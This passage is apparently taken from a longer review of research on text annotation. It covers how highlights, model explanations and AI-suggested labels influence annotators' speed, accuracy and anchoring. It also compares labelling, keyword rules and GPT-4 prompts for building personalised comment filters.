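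The team counted good and suboptimal highlights as useful. It randomly assigned each worker to one of six conditions. In four, 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts had useful highlights and the rest had neutral or bad ones. In the fifth, workers saw all the highlights for each text combined, and in the sixth they saw none. If a text had only useful highlights or only useless ones, the team added the missing kind. The team told workers only that the highlighting might help. After passing a page of test questions, workers could judge up to 18 texts, shown three per page.

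### Faster answers, but not better ones

The first experiment collected 14,085 judgements from 1,337 workers. Useful highlights did not make them significantly more accurate. On the question about age, the median worker was right 78% of the time when every text had a useful highlight and 67% of the time without highlights, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. On the other two questions, median accuracy was the same with and without highlights, at 67% for social technology and 94% for books. The median is a coarse measure because workers judged only eight or nine abstracts each on average.

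Poor highlights did some harm. On social technology, workers who saw only useless highlights were significantly less accurate than those who saw only useful ones, but not significantly less accurate than those who saw none. On book reviews, workers in the 33% condition did significantly worse than every other group, including the one without highlights.

Useful highlights saved time on two of the three questions. For book reviews, the median decision took 9.5 seconds when every text had a useful highlight and 15.6 seconds without highlights. For social technology, the median without highlights was 32.5 seconds, and nearly every kind of highlighting reduced it significantly. The fastest group, at 18.5 seconds, saw only useless highlights, so the time saved on this question can't have come entirely from good guidance. Workers may have read less once something was highlighted. On the question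 about age, highlights saved almost no time, probably because workers could already scan for an age or a phrase like "older adults".

The next table shows F1 on the social technology question, grouped by the grade the researchers gave each text's highlight. Without highlights, F1 over all the texts was 0.717.

| Texts with useful highlights | Bad | Neutral | Suboptimal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
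| 0% | 0.333 | 0.700 | – | – |
| 33% | 0.178 | 0.685 | 0.589 | 0.731 |
| 66% | 0.551 | 0.681 | 0.556 | 0.725 |
| 100% | – | – | 0.710 | 0.744 |

Neutral highlights did little harm, while the scores for bad highlights are far below 0.717. But those scores and the 0.717 come from different sets of texts. Many of the bad highlights came from workers who had presumably misunderstood the text, so these texts may have been harder to begin with.

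F1 also depends on the share of papers that are relevant. Suppose workers recognise 80% of the relevant papers and wrongly accept 30% of the others. Their F1 is 0.71 if 40% of the papers are relevant, as in the full set, but 0.36 if 10% are. If few of the papers with bad highlights were relevant, F1 could be very low even if the highlights had no effect. A fair test would compare judgements of the same papers with and without the bad highlights. The team released its individual judgements with *Crowdsourced dataset to study the generation and impact of text highlighting* (2019), so someone could still make this comparison.

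### Why mixed highlights can be worse than bad ones

Workers were less accurate on book reviews when 33% of the highlights were useful than when none were, and decisions also took longer in the 33% condition. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that workers learn to ignore highlights that are never useful and look elsewhere in the text. In the 33% condition, one of the three texts on each page had a useful highlight, so workers had a regular reason to keep looking at the highlights.

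If this is right, improving a very poor highlighting tool could at first make people's labels worse. The evidence is indirect, though. If workers had simply ignored the highlights, they should have taken about as long as those who saw none, but on social technology they were much faster. The F1 scores for bad highlights don't fit neatly either. Workers should be misled most often when they have most reason to trust the highlights, but the score was highest in the 66% condition. The entry test may also have affected the results. If its texts had misleading highlights too, workers who relied on them would have been more likely to fail, and those who remained would have ignored highlights from the start.

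Professional translators have described a similar reaction. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 translators corrected machine translations, and some of the translators saw possible errors highlighted. After finding errors that weren't highlighted, some started to disregard the highlights and check every sentence. Most also said that the highlights hadn't influenced their editing, but translators working into Italian changed more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while those working into Dutch changed about a third less. There were only three translators per condition in each language, so personal habits may explain part of these differences.

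The highlights did help with obvious mistakes. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, and translators who saw highlights corrected 16–20% more of them.

### Longer pages

The second experiment used only long abstracts and the social technology question, with useful highlights on 83% of the texts. When each page had six abstracts instead of three, highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.4 seconds to 13.1. When the team kept three abstracts per page but doubled the number of pages to 12, highlights cut it by 34%. Median accuracy was 67% in every condition.

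The 44% may overstate the benefit, because many workers left as soon as they saw the longer page. Only 23% of workers assigned to the version without highlights took the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to the version with highlights. Ramírez and colleagues warn that the workers who stayed without highlights were probably more committed, which would bias the comparison of accuracy. More committed workers may also read more slowly, which would bias the comparison of times. The difference in take-up still matters to a project that pays people to label texts, because it has to persuade them to start.

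### Highlights chosen by a model

In the third experiment, with 8,129 judgements from 1,035 workers, three algorithms chose the highlights. BertSum and Refresh pick sentences for a summary without knowing what question the worker has to answer. Bert-QA looks for a passage that answers a particular question. The table shows the share of useful highlights and the F1 of the workers who saw them:

| Highlights | Age: useful | Age: F1 | Social technology: useful | Social technology: F1 | Books: useful | Books: F1 |
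|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertSum | 38% | 0.831 | 43% | 0.684 | 56% | 0.891 |
| Refresh | 24% | 0.817 | 18% | 0.677 | 62% | 0.907 |
| Bert-QA | 49% | 0.842 | 40% | 0.678 | 59% | 0.911 |
| All three combined | – | 0.860 | – | 0.685 | – | 0.918 |
| Only useful ones | 100% | 0.863 | 100% | 0.712 | 100% | 0.924 |
| None | – | 0.858 | – | 0.733 | – | 0.938 |

In the first experiment, highlighting had looked promising when 66% to 100% of the highlights were useful. No single algorithm reached that range, and each gave a lower F1 than plain text on all three questions. Bert-QA had the particular weakness of searching for a passage about social technology even in papers that had nothing to do with it, and the passages it found could be misleading.

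These algorithms date from 2018 and 2019. Current language models would surely choose better passages, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes a newer system for a similar task, which highlights passages in research papers and adds a language model's reasons. In a pilot, three expert reviewers agreed with the system 91% of the time and needed less than a minute per article instead of 20 minutes. But their agreement is weak evidence that the system is accurate if its highlights can influence them.

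*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) provides a more informative test, although its models are no longer current either. The models answered maths and reading questions and highlighted the facts they had used, both in the question and in the answer. Two groups of students, 63 in total, then judged whether each answer was right, one group with the highlights and the other without. Students with highlights took 47 seconds per answer, compared with 62 for those without. They correctly judged 84% of the right answers, compared with 79%, but only 55% of the wrong ones, compared with 72%. With about 30 students in each group, the gain on right answers could easily be chance, while the loss on wrong ones is probably too large to be.

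Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights should still improve accuracy overall. Based on their averages, highlights help if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But with uncertainty sampling, a classifier might be right on only half of the chosen texts. The same averages would then give 70% accuracy with highlights and 76% without. These figures are only a rough guide, because checking a finished answer is a different task from labelling a text.

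People's opinions of highlights are a poor substitute for such measurements. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), annotators who labelled sponsored social media posts with help from ChatGPT all named the highlighted words as a helpful feature, but the study also found evidence that the explanations had biased them. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), 166 people compared highlighted words with written explanations of why a review might be fake. They found the written explanations easier to understand and more persuasive, but persuasiveness is no advantage if the classifier is wrong.

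### Showing an explanation during active learning

Highlights can also come from the classifier that the annotator is training. These highlights show which words affected its score, whether or not those words are good evidence. An explanation of Jigsaw's score for "I am a gay man" would highlight "gay". An annotator who knows the subject well would probably recognise the mistake, as one Mocha user did with the rule about sisters, but a less confident annotator might take the highlight as a reason to agree with the classifier.

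Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, found signs of both reactions, though with census records instead of texts. They asked 36 crowd workers to judge whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. The software chose the records by entropy sampling and retrained a logistic regression classifier after every answer. A third of the workers saw only the record, a third also saw the classifier's prediction, and a third saw the record, the prediction and an explanation. For the explanation, the software multiplied each feature of the record, such as occupation or marital status, by its weight and showed the five largest results in a bar chart.

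Every worker judged 20 records chosen by a classifier that had started with two labels, and 20 chosen by one that had already learned from about 200 correct labels:

| What workers saw | Agreed with new classifier | Agreed with trained classifier | Correct, new classifier | Correct, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 55.0% | 47.9% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| Record and prediction | 58.3% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 58.8% |
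| Record, prediction and explanation | 62.9% | 60.0% | 63.3% | 55.0% |

Workers who saw an explanation agreed with the classifier more often but were not right more often. With only 12 people per group, these averages are weak evidence. Ghai and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they took into account how well people had done on practice questions. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing the explanation helped people who had done well and harmed those who had done badly. The second group were more likely to accept wrong predictions, which Ghai and colleagues call anchoring. This had no measurable effect on the classifiers, but 20 answers could hardly have changed a classifier trained on 200 correct labels.

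The explanations also had benefits. Workers who saw them trusted the new classifier less and the trained one more, as they should have. They rated explanations of correct predictions higher than explanations of wrong ones, so their ratings could give the classifier information that a label doesn't contain. Some also commented on individual weights, for instance that the classifier put too much weight on being married, which an ordinary label can't express.

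In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations, including highlighted words, with 1,626 people on three tasks. Two of the tasks involved deciding whether beer or book reviews were favourable. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, people did no better with explanations than with just the AI's answer and its confidence.

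Explanations may have less influence on people who do this work every day. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found that professional moderators often ignored generic explanations, which had no effect on their speed. Structured explanations cut their decision time by 7.4%, a much smaller reduction than among crowd workers.

### Emphasis that readers can check

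*AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024) argues that people can correct an AI system's choice only if they notice it and have enough context to judge it. They may not be able to do this with a summary, because it doesn't show what the system left out. Gu, Arawjo and colleagues tried to solve this problem in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) by keeping every word on the page. Their software has GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, shorten each paragraph repeatedly by deleting words. It then displays the full text, with the words that GPT-4 deleted first in the lightest grey. The darkest words form grammatical sentences, so people can read those alone or include the grey words for more detail.

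In a test with 18 people and passages from a graduate admissions exam, participants answered more questions correctly with highlighting than with plain text, and finished about a minute faster than the 9 minutes 15 seconds they needed with plain text. There is much less evidence that they could notice the software's mistakes, mainly one participant's complaint that some transition words were grey. Twelve participants liked being able to skip words, and readers who skip the grey words won't notice if an important one is among them, even though those words are still legible.

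Gu and colleagues also tested a cruder method that made common words lighter and rare words darker. Participants could still read every word, but they scored significantly lower than with plain text. They rated this method's choices as making little sense (2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.9 for the main method), so they apparently noticed that the emphasis was poor but were still hindered by it.

### Remedies and their evidence

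Ramírez and colleagues suggest combining several people's highlights. Each word's score is the share of people who marked it. Words that score at least 0.33 are highlighted, with a stronger colour for higher scores. If four of five people mark one sentence and the fifth marks another, the first sentence scores 0.8 and is highlighted in a strong colour. The other scores 0.2, which is too low to be highlighted.

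F1 was higher with combined highlights than without highlights on all three questions: 0.845 against 0.830 for age, 0.727 against 0.717 for social technology, and 0.945 against 0.937 for books. These gains are small, and those for age and social technology are smaller than the difference between two runs of the same condition. When the team repeated the condition without highlights in the third experiment, F1 was 0.028 higher for age and 0.016 higher for social technology than before.

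Combining the three algorithms' highlights worked less well, and F1 stayed below the plain-text score on two questions. One reason is that most of their highlights were useless on two of the questions, and combining highlights can't help much when most of them are wrong. The threshold may be another reason, because with three sources, a word that only one of them selects scores 0.333. If the team kept the same threshold, that score was just enough for a highlight, so the method would have made isolated mistakes paler without removing them.

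They also suggest showing only the highlights that an algorithm is confident about. They didn't test this, but the condition with only useful machine-made highlights roughly shows what a perfect filter could achieve. That condition saved time on social technology and books, but F1 on both was still slightly lower than with plain text. Such a filter also fits badly with uncertainty sampling, because most of the texts people had to label would have no highlights.

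When the AI was confident, Bansal and colleagues highlighted only the words that supported its answer. Otherwise, they also highlighted the words that supported the alternative. In a review that starts with praise and ends in disappointment, highlighting both sets of words draws attention to both parts. People seemed somewhat less inclined to follow the AI's uncertain answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

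Experiments by Ramírez and colleagues give some support for leaving out highlights altogether, since no kind of highlighting made workers significantly more accurate than plain text did. Leaving highlights out therefore mainly slows workers down, and it may not do so when they can answer the question by scanning for a number or a phrase.

A compromise is to let people judge first and show them the model's output afterwards, as Ghai and colleagues recommend. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) worked this way with a language model. Its output included some cases they had overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. *WhoSaidIt* did not compare this order with showing the output first, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Highlights shown this late would also save little reading time, because the annotator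 has already read the text.

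## What happens when annotators are shown suggested labels

A suggested label gives annotators an answer they only have to accept, whereas a highlighted phrase points them towards evidence. In many projects, a language model now labels the texts and people review the results. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much such suggestions change people's labels. They preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data, and gathered more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers.

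The texts were quotes from recorded community conversations. New Yorkers talked about vaccines and finding help during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Bostonians discussed problems in marginalised communities. Annotators selected every theme that applied to each quote. The New York list had 20 themes, such as the influence of family and friends on health decisions.

The team took 200 quotes from each city, and five people labelled each quote. A theme counted if at least three of the five chose it. For New York, one group saw no suggestions. Three others saw GPT-4's suggestions, one as a line of text, one as the same line marked as coming from AI, and one as labels already highlighted in the answer form. A fifth group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1. For Boston, the team compared GPT-4's text suggestions with no suggestions.

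### Labels that follow the model

Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked for the New York quotes. With suggestions, they chose 81–87%, depending on the display:

| Annotators who had to agree | GPT-4's themes chosen without suggestions | GPT-4's themes chosen with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
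| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels in the form produced the 38%. When Llama made the suggestions, the majority chose 65% of them.

Annotators were no faster with suggestions. On the New York quotes, they took an average of 54 seconds unaided, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 with text suggestions. But annotators who saw suggestions also had to rate them after each quote. The highlighted labels saved time only if this rating took more than 12 seconds, and the text suggestions only if it took more than 24. The rating was a single question with three possible answers, so the text suggestions probably saved no time.

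People who saw suggestions for the New York quotes reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but their actual understanding did not change measurably. Annotators failed 11.6% of the check questions overall, with no significant difference between groups. Those questions used themes that nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed on, so they would identify someone who wasn't reading but not someone who had accepted a doubtful suggestion.

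### The same answers with a higher score

GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against labels from people who worked without suggestions. Exactly the same answers scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

The effect is easiest to follow on one theme, "Basing decisions on data", for speakers who had considered research or evidence when deciding about the vaccine. The unaided majority found it in 4 of the 200 quotes, and the majority with suggestions found it in 19. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4 itself chose this theme 12 times, but that can't be right. Even if all 12 quotes had been among the 19, F1 would have been 0.77, and the reported score is 0.81. The 12 seems to be Llama's count. Other figures in the same table imply 18 for GPT-4, which fits the scores both with and without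 suggestions:

| "Basing decisions on data" | Unaided annotators | Annotators with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes chosen by GPT-4 | 18 | 18 |
| Quotes chosen by the majority | 4 | 19 |
| Quotes chosen by both | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-4's precision | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4's recall | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

A researcher would conclude from the unaided labels that data rarely influenced these New Yorkers, but from the labels made with suggestions that data was as common a personal motive as wanting to get back to normal.

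The annotators did not accept every suggested label. On "Reflections on the conversation", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.13 to only 0.40. On discussion of life after the pandemic, it stayed at 0.81 because the annotators and the model had already largely agreed.

### What a model would learn from these labels

Schroeder and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, but the reconstructed counts suggest what would happen. GPT-4 assigned the theme "Basing decisions on data" to 18 quotes, and the labels made without suggestions differ from GPT-4's on 14 of them. A model that labels like GPT-4 would learn from these labels to assign the theme much less often. The labels made with suggestions differ on only 3 of the 18 quotes and add the theme to 4 others, so training on them would leave the model assigning the theme about as often as before. If the unaided annotators were right, most of their correction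 is missing from the labels made with suggestions.

Suggested labels can weaken corrections to a classifier because annotators sometimes adopt wrong suggestions. If a logistic regression classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, a correct label from an annotator who saw no suggestion lowers the weight of each word that occurs once by 0.09. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted a model's wrong suggestions 61% of the time. At that rate, counting the wrong label as 1 and the correct one as 0, the average label is 0.61 and the average change is 0.1 × (0.61 − 0.9) = −0.029, about a third of the full correction.

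Collecting more labels of this kind doesn't solve the problem, because the changes cancel out once the classifier's probability has fallen to 0.61, still on the wrong side of the boundary. Majority voting makes the error more likely. If each of five annotators independently has a 61% chance of accepting the wrong label, the majority accepts it 70% of the time. Voting helps only when each annotator is less than 50% likely to accept the error. At 40% each, the majority is wrong 32% of the time.

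### Whether the suggestions improved the labels

All of this assumes that the unaided labels were better, and they may not have been. Schroeder and colleagues point out that crowd workers can be noisy judges of subjective themes, and agreement in their pilot was only low to moderate. It is also easy to overlook a theme when checking a quote against 20 of them. Suppose each annotator notices a valid theme 30% of the time. A majority of five annotators will then notice it only 16% of the time. If a suggestion raises each annotator's rate to 80%, a majority will record the theme 94% of the time. Suggestions could therefore produce a jump as large as the one from 4 quotes to 19 by helping annotators notice valid themes they would otherwise miss.

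GPT-4's and Llama's labels also matched each other more closely (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's matched the unaided crowd's. This could be because the crowd was careless or because both models interpreted the themes differently from people. Schroeder and colleagues suspect a difference in interpretation for "Health Education & Support", where GPT-4's F1 against the unaided labels was only 0.20.

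Higher agreement between annotators doesn't show that suggestions made their labels more accurate, because people who follow the same suggestion agree whether or not it is right. Two annotators who are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no label, and who make independent mistakes, agree on 58% of texts. If each copies the suggestion 80% of the time and otherwise judges alone, they agree on 89% of texts where the suggestion is right and 76% where it is wrong. Where it is wrong, their accuracy falls from 70% to 14%.

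Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, had the same people label social media comments about housing, first unaided and then with a language model's suggestions. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar change, so differences between the two sets of comments probably don't explain the shift. Francis and colleagues think the convergence eroded people's own perspectives. Some questions, such as how worried a commenter sounds, may have several reasonable answers, and losing that variety can matter even if no individual label is wrong.

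To separate improvement from anchoring, a study needs reference labels that people chose without the model, and separate results for right and wrong suggestions. Anchoring lowers accuracy where the suggestions are wrong, compared with similar annotators working unaided, even if useful suggestions raise it where they are right. The community workers who wrote the list of themes for the New York quotes had also labelled quotes from the conversations, so their labels could serve as the reference. If those labels cover the same 200 quotes, someone could check whether the suggestions moved the crowd's labels closer to the community workers' or further away. Schroeder and colleagues don't report this comparison.

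### Deliberately wrong suggestions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants answered 122 items where a model had low confidence, either alone or with the model's two most likely answers shown. Seeing those answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be chance. This is evidence that the suggestions helped without measurable harm. People often adopted wrong suggestions, but many of them would presumably have got those items wrong anyway.

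In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 annotators ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures themselves, so they could control the errors, and experts had established the right answers. Annotators caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company.

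Those last errors most resemble a disagreement over what a label means. But the 31% doesn't measure anchoring, because every annotator saw suggestions and there was no unaided group for comparison. Misunderstanding may explain much of it. For one table, the suggested figure was correct, but recognising this required specialist knowledge. Only 21% of annotators accepted the figure, whereas anyone deferring to the AI would have done so.

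### Experts are affected too

Crowd workers may be unusually willing to accept suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, studied six analysts who labelled school improvement plans by topic. The analysts had agreed on the list of 13 topics themselves. Some plans came with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions plus a warning to be sceptical of them:

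| | Unaided | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Model's precision against the analysts' labels | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Model's recall against the analysts' labels | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The model's scores rose here too, so inflated scores are not limited to crowd workers. How often the analysts used each topic did not change significantly, whereas the New York theme went from 4 quotes to 19. But with only 12 plans, the study could have missed moderate changes. The analysts also worked unaided first and with the warning last, so practice may explain some of the higher agreement.

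Suggestions also seem to have affected which topics the analysts chose. The analysts worked in pairs on other plans before agreeing on their list. The unaided pair proposed 15 topics, the pair with suggestions 8, and the pair with suggestions and a warning 11. One pair per condition is very little evidence, but the final list included five topics that were not among the model's suggestions.

The strongest results come from medical images, where researchers can often establish the right answer independently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct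 rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI system whose mistakes nobody had planned. The experts were more accurate overall the second time. But in about 7% of the 560 assessments, an expert who had been right at first gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of these experts might have changed their answers anyway.

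Rosbach and colleagues also describe a standard measure of how far advice moves a person:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)**

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and then says 30% has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. This weight can be undefined or fall outside 0 to 1, so the team also fitted a statistical model to all the answers. In that model, the AI's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate.

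Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway is generally a rational response to well-meant, independent advice, so it isn't necessarily a bias. But the AI was very accurate on only about half of the images, and an expert who moved halfway on all of them would have moved towards its errors too. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, and time pressure made people rely on it more.

### Protecting the independent judgement

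Warnings have had little effect so far. Akter and colleagues' analysts agreed with the model almost as often after a warning as without one, and Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers readily accepted suggestions even when told on screen that they came from AI. Beck and colleagues offered some annotators a bonus for accuracy and began some sessions with three wrong suggestions, but neither change made annotators noticeably more accurate. Annotators who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

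Beck and colleagues made rejecting a suggestion more work for half of their annotators, who had to enter the right figure each time, and that group rejected fewer suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the group also rejected fewer correct suggestions. But a project that collects labels to correct a model still has good reason to make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it.

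People who often edit a model's suggestions may still be influenced by them. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo asked people to mark events in videos, starting from segments that a model had proposed. Annotators accepted 24% of the segments unchanged and never deleted one. They moved boundaries, changed labels, and split or merged segments, all of which can leave the model's basic division of the video in place.

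Another approach is to give people evidence instead of an answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with people fact-checking AI-written text. Showing them an AI's label, explanation and confidence led to over-reliance, while showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Explanations were also a problem in *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), where people who saw a language model's explanations agreed more with its labels. That paper recommends cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think about a suggestion before they can act on it.

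The most direct safeguard is to have annotators answer before they see the model's output, as they did for more than 10,000 items in *WhoSaidIt*. An expert then reviewed the items on which the annotators and the model disagreed. By the counts above, this would mean reviewing 14 of the 200 quotes for "Basing decisions on data". The procedure keeps every correction on record. It can't catch mistakes that the person and the model both make, and the expert could be anchored too unless the screen hides which label came from the model. The time lost by answering first may not matter, since Schroeder and colleagues' text suggestions probably saved no time.

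Projects that need suggestions for speed can still avoid the inflated scores by evaluating on a separate random sample, as with active learning, if people label that sample without suggestions. The sample has to be large enough for the rarest label that matters. If a theme occurs in 2% of quotes, as this one did in the unaided labels, 200 quotes will contain about four examples, and changing one label can change recall by 25 percentage points.

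## Labelling compared with writing rules and writing prompts

Someone who already knows what they want from a classifier could write it down, either as a list of forbidden words or as an instruction to a language model. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people try both methods, as well as labelling, on the same task.

### Three ways to build a filter

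The participants, mostly undergraduates with no programming experience, imagined that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos about gun control had gone viral. They had to build a filter that removed the comments they didn't want. The researchers chose real comments from three videos by a left-leaning news show, so that about half were toxic according to an automatic toxicity score.

Each participant first labelled 100 comments "keep" or "remove", and these labels served as that person's ground truth. On average, participants wanted to remove 35 of the 100. On half of the comments, no more than 75% of participants chose the same label, so a single filter could not have suited everyone.

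Participants then used the three systems in random order. They had 15 minutes with each, not counting time spent waiting for the software.

In the labelling system, people marked more comments "keep" or "remove". The software converted each comment into numbers that represent its meaning and trained naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, on the labels. It chose new comments by uncertainty sampling.

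The rule system was a simpler version of AutoMod, a tool that Reddit's moderators use. A rule removed every comment containing a phrase from the user's list. If the user added a second list, the rule removed only comments that matched both. The user could also list exceptions. A language model suggested similar phrases, and the software could also catch spelling variants such as "coooool".

In the prompt system, participants described unwanted comments in ordinary language and could add examples. GPT-4 then decided which comments fitted the description. The prompt and rule systems both showed their decisions on sample comments, along with the rule or prompt responsible for each removal.

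### Results after 5 and 15 minutes

The table shows the average differences between the methods. Asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

| Comparison | Minutes | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | 5 | +0.017 | +0.131* | +0.190* | +0.159* |
| Prompts minus labels | 15 | −0.003 | +0.074 | +0.205* | +0.141* |
| Prompts minus rules | 5 | +0.021 | +0.031 | +0.277* | +0.155* |
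| Prompts minus rules | 15 | +0.001 | −0.023 | +0.232* | +0.105* |
| Rules minus labels | 5 | −0.004 | +0.100 | −0.087 | +0.005 |
| Rules minus labels | 15 | −0.004 | +0.097* | −0.027 | +0.036 |

Prompts had the highest F1 and reached 95% of their peak within five minutes, but improved little after that. Recall with rules kept rising for the full 15 minutes, and recall with labels rose more slowly. Participants had trouble raising precision with any method. They tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing their existing rules or prompts, which they found harder.

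Prompts had the highest F1, but the three methods were almost equally accurate. Recall was 0.205 higher with prompts than with labels, so of the 35 comments to remove, prompts caught about seven more. For accuracy to stay the same, prompts must also have removed about seven more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on the person. One participant would rather lose a few good posts than see bad ones, while another worried about ending up in an echo chamber. Lowering the labelling system's threshold for removal might have had a similar effect without any prompt.

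The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model behind it. GPT-4 could already recognise threats and insults, whereas the naive Bayes classifier had to learn from about 133 labels what to remove. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they paired each method with its usual kind of software and didn't test other pairings. Giving GPT-4 the same labels as examples would have been a fairer test of labelling.

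The comparison may also have favoured prompts, because everyone had labelled 100 comments before building any filter. Labelling may have helped people work out what they wanted, which matters more when they have to put it into words.

### One preference, three methods

One participant struggled to make the prompt system distinguish threats from comments that merely used the words "shoot" or "kill". Suppose a user with this preference starts by writing a rule. The comments below are invented:

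| Comment | User wants to | "Shoot" or "kill" | The same, plus "senator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone should shoot that senator" | Remove | Removes | Removes |
| "Police shoot first and ask later" | Keep | Removes | Keeps |
| "That senator lets criminals kill children" | Keep | Removes | Removes |
| "That senator had better watch his back" | Remove | Keeps | Keeps |

The second list corrects one mistake and leaves two. Making "criminals" an exception would let the third comment through, but it would also let through "Someone should shoot that senator and the other criminals". No list of violent words will catch the fourth comment. The advantage of the rule is that the user can see exactly why it fails.

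A prompt such as "Remove comments that threaten violence against a person" would probably handle all four. A comment like "If they come for my guns, they'll regret it" is harder, because some people would call it a threat and others bluster. If GPT-4 removes it and the user disagrees, the user has to explain in words how it differs from a threat, and may not be able to. Participants found that GPT-4 often interpreted their descriptions too broadly. For example, GPT-4 removed the comment "Jessica is the best" when given a prompt about harmful descriptions. Adding examples didn't always help, since GPT-4 sometimes kept a comment that the user had pasted into the prompt as one to remove.

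With labels, the user only has to click "keep". But a single label doesn't show the user's reason, and the classifier needs enough threats to learn from. If 1% of the comments were threats, 133 random ones would include one or two. Uncertainty sampling might find more, but only if the classifier's predictions for them were uncertain. One participant who wanted to remove calls for violence complained that they had the criterion in mind but no such comments to label. Writing a minimal pair, as the film-review workers did, could get around this, but the system didn't let users add one.

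### Which method suits which preference

Participants found labelling easiest when they could recognise an unwanted comment but not say what made it unwanted. Prompts suited people with a clear, general preference, such as not seeing hate speech. Rules suited specific topics, such as a bombing that someone didn't want to read about. Rules also gave users the most control, which matters to moderators who have to justify their decisions to a community.

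This pattern comes from interviews and survey answers. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether labels produced better filters than prompts for people with vague preferences. Participants rated labelling as less mentally demanding and less frustrating than writing rules or prompts. But they looked at only 53 comments on average when writing prompts, compared with 133 when labelling and 127 when writing rules, and seeing fewer comments is an advantage if they are abusive. When participants ranked the systems for real use, no method was significantly more popular than the others.

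Many participants combined the methods without being asked to. Some wrote prompts that were really rules, such as an instruction to remove texts that call people "stupid, dumb, idiots". Others filled their prompts with misclassified comments, which amounts to labelling.

### Drafting a prompt from labels

Wang and colleagues proposed that a language model could infer a user's preference from a few labels and suggest a prompt, then revise the prompt using difficult cases the user had labelled. They also suggested splitting a complicated prompt into separate conditions, so that users could see which one had caused a mistake.

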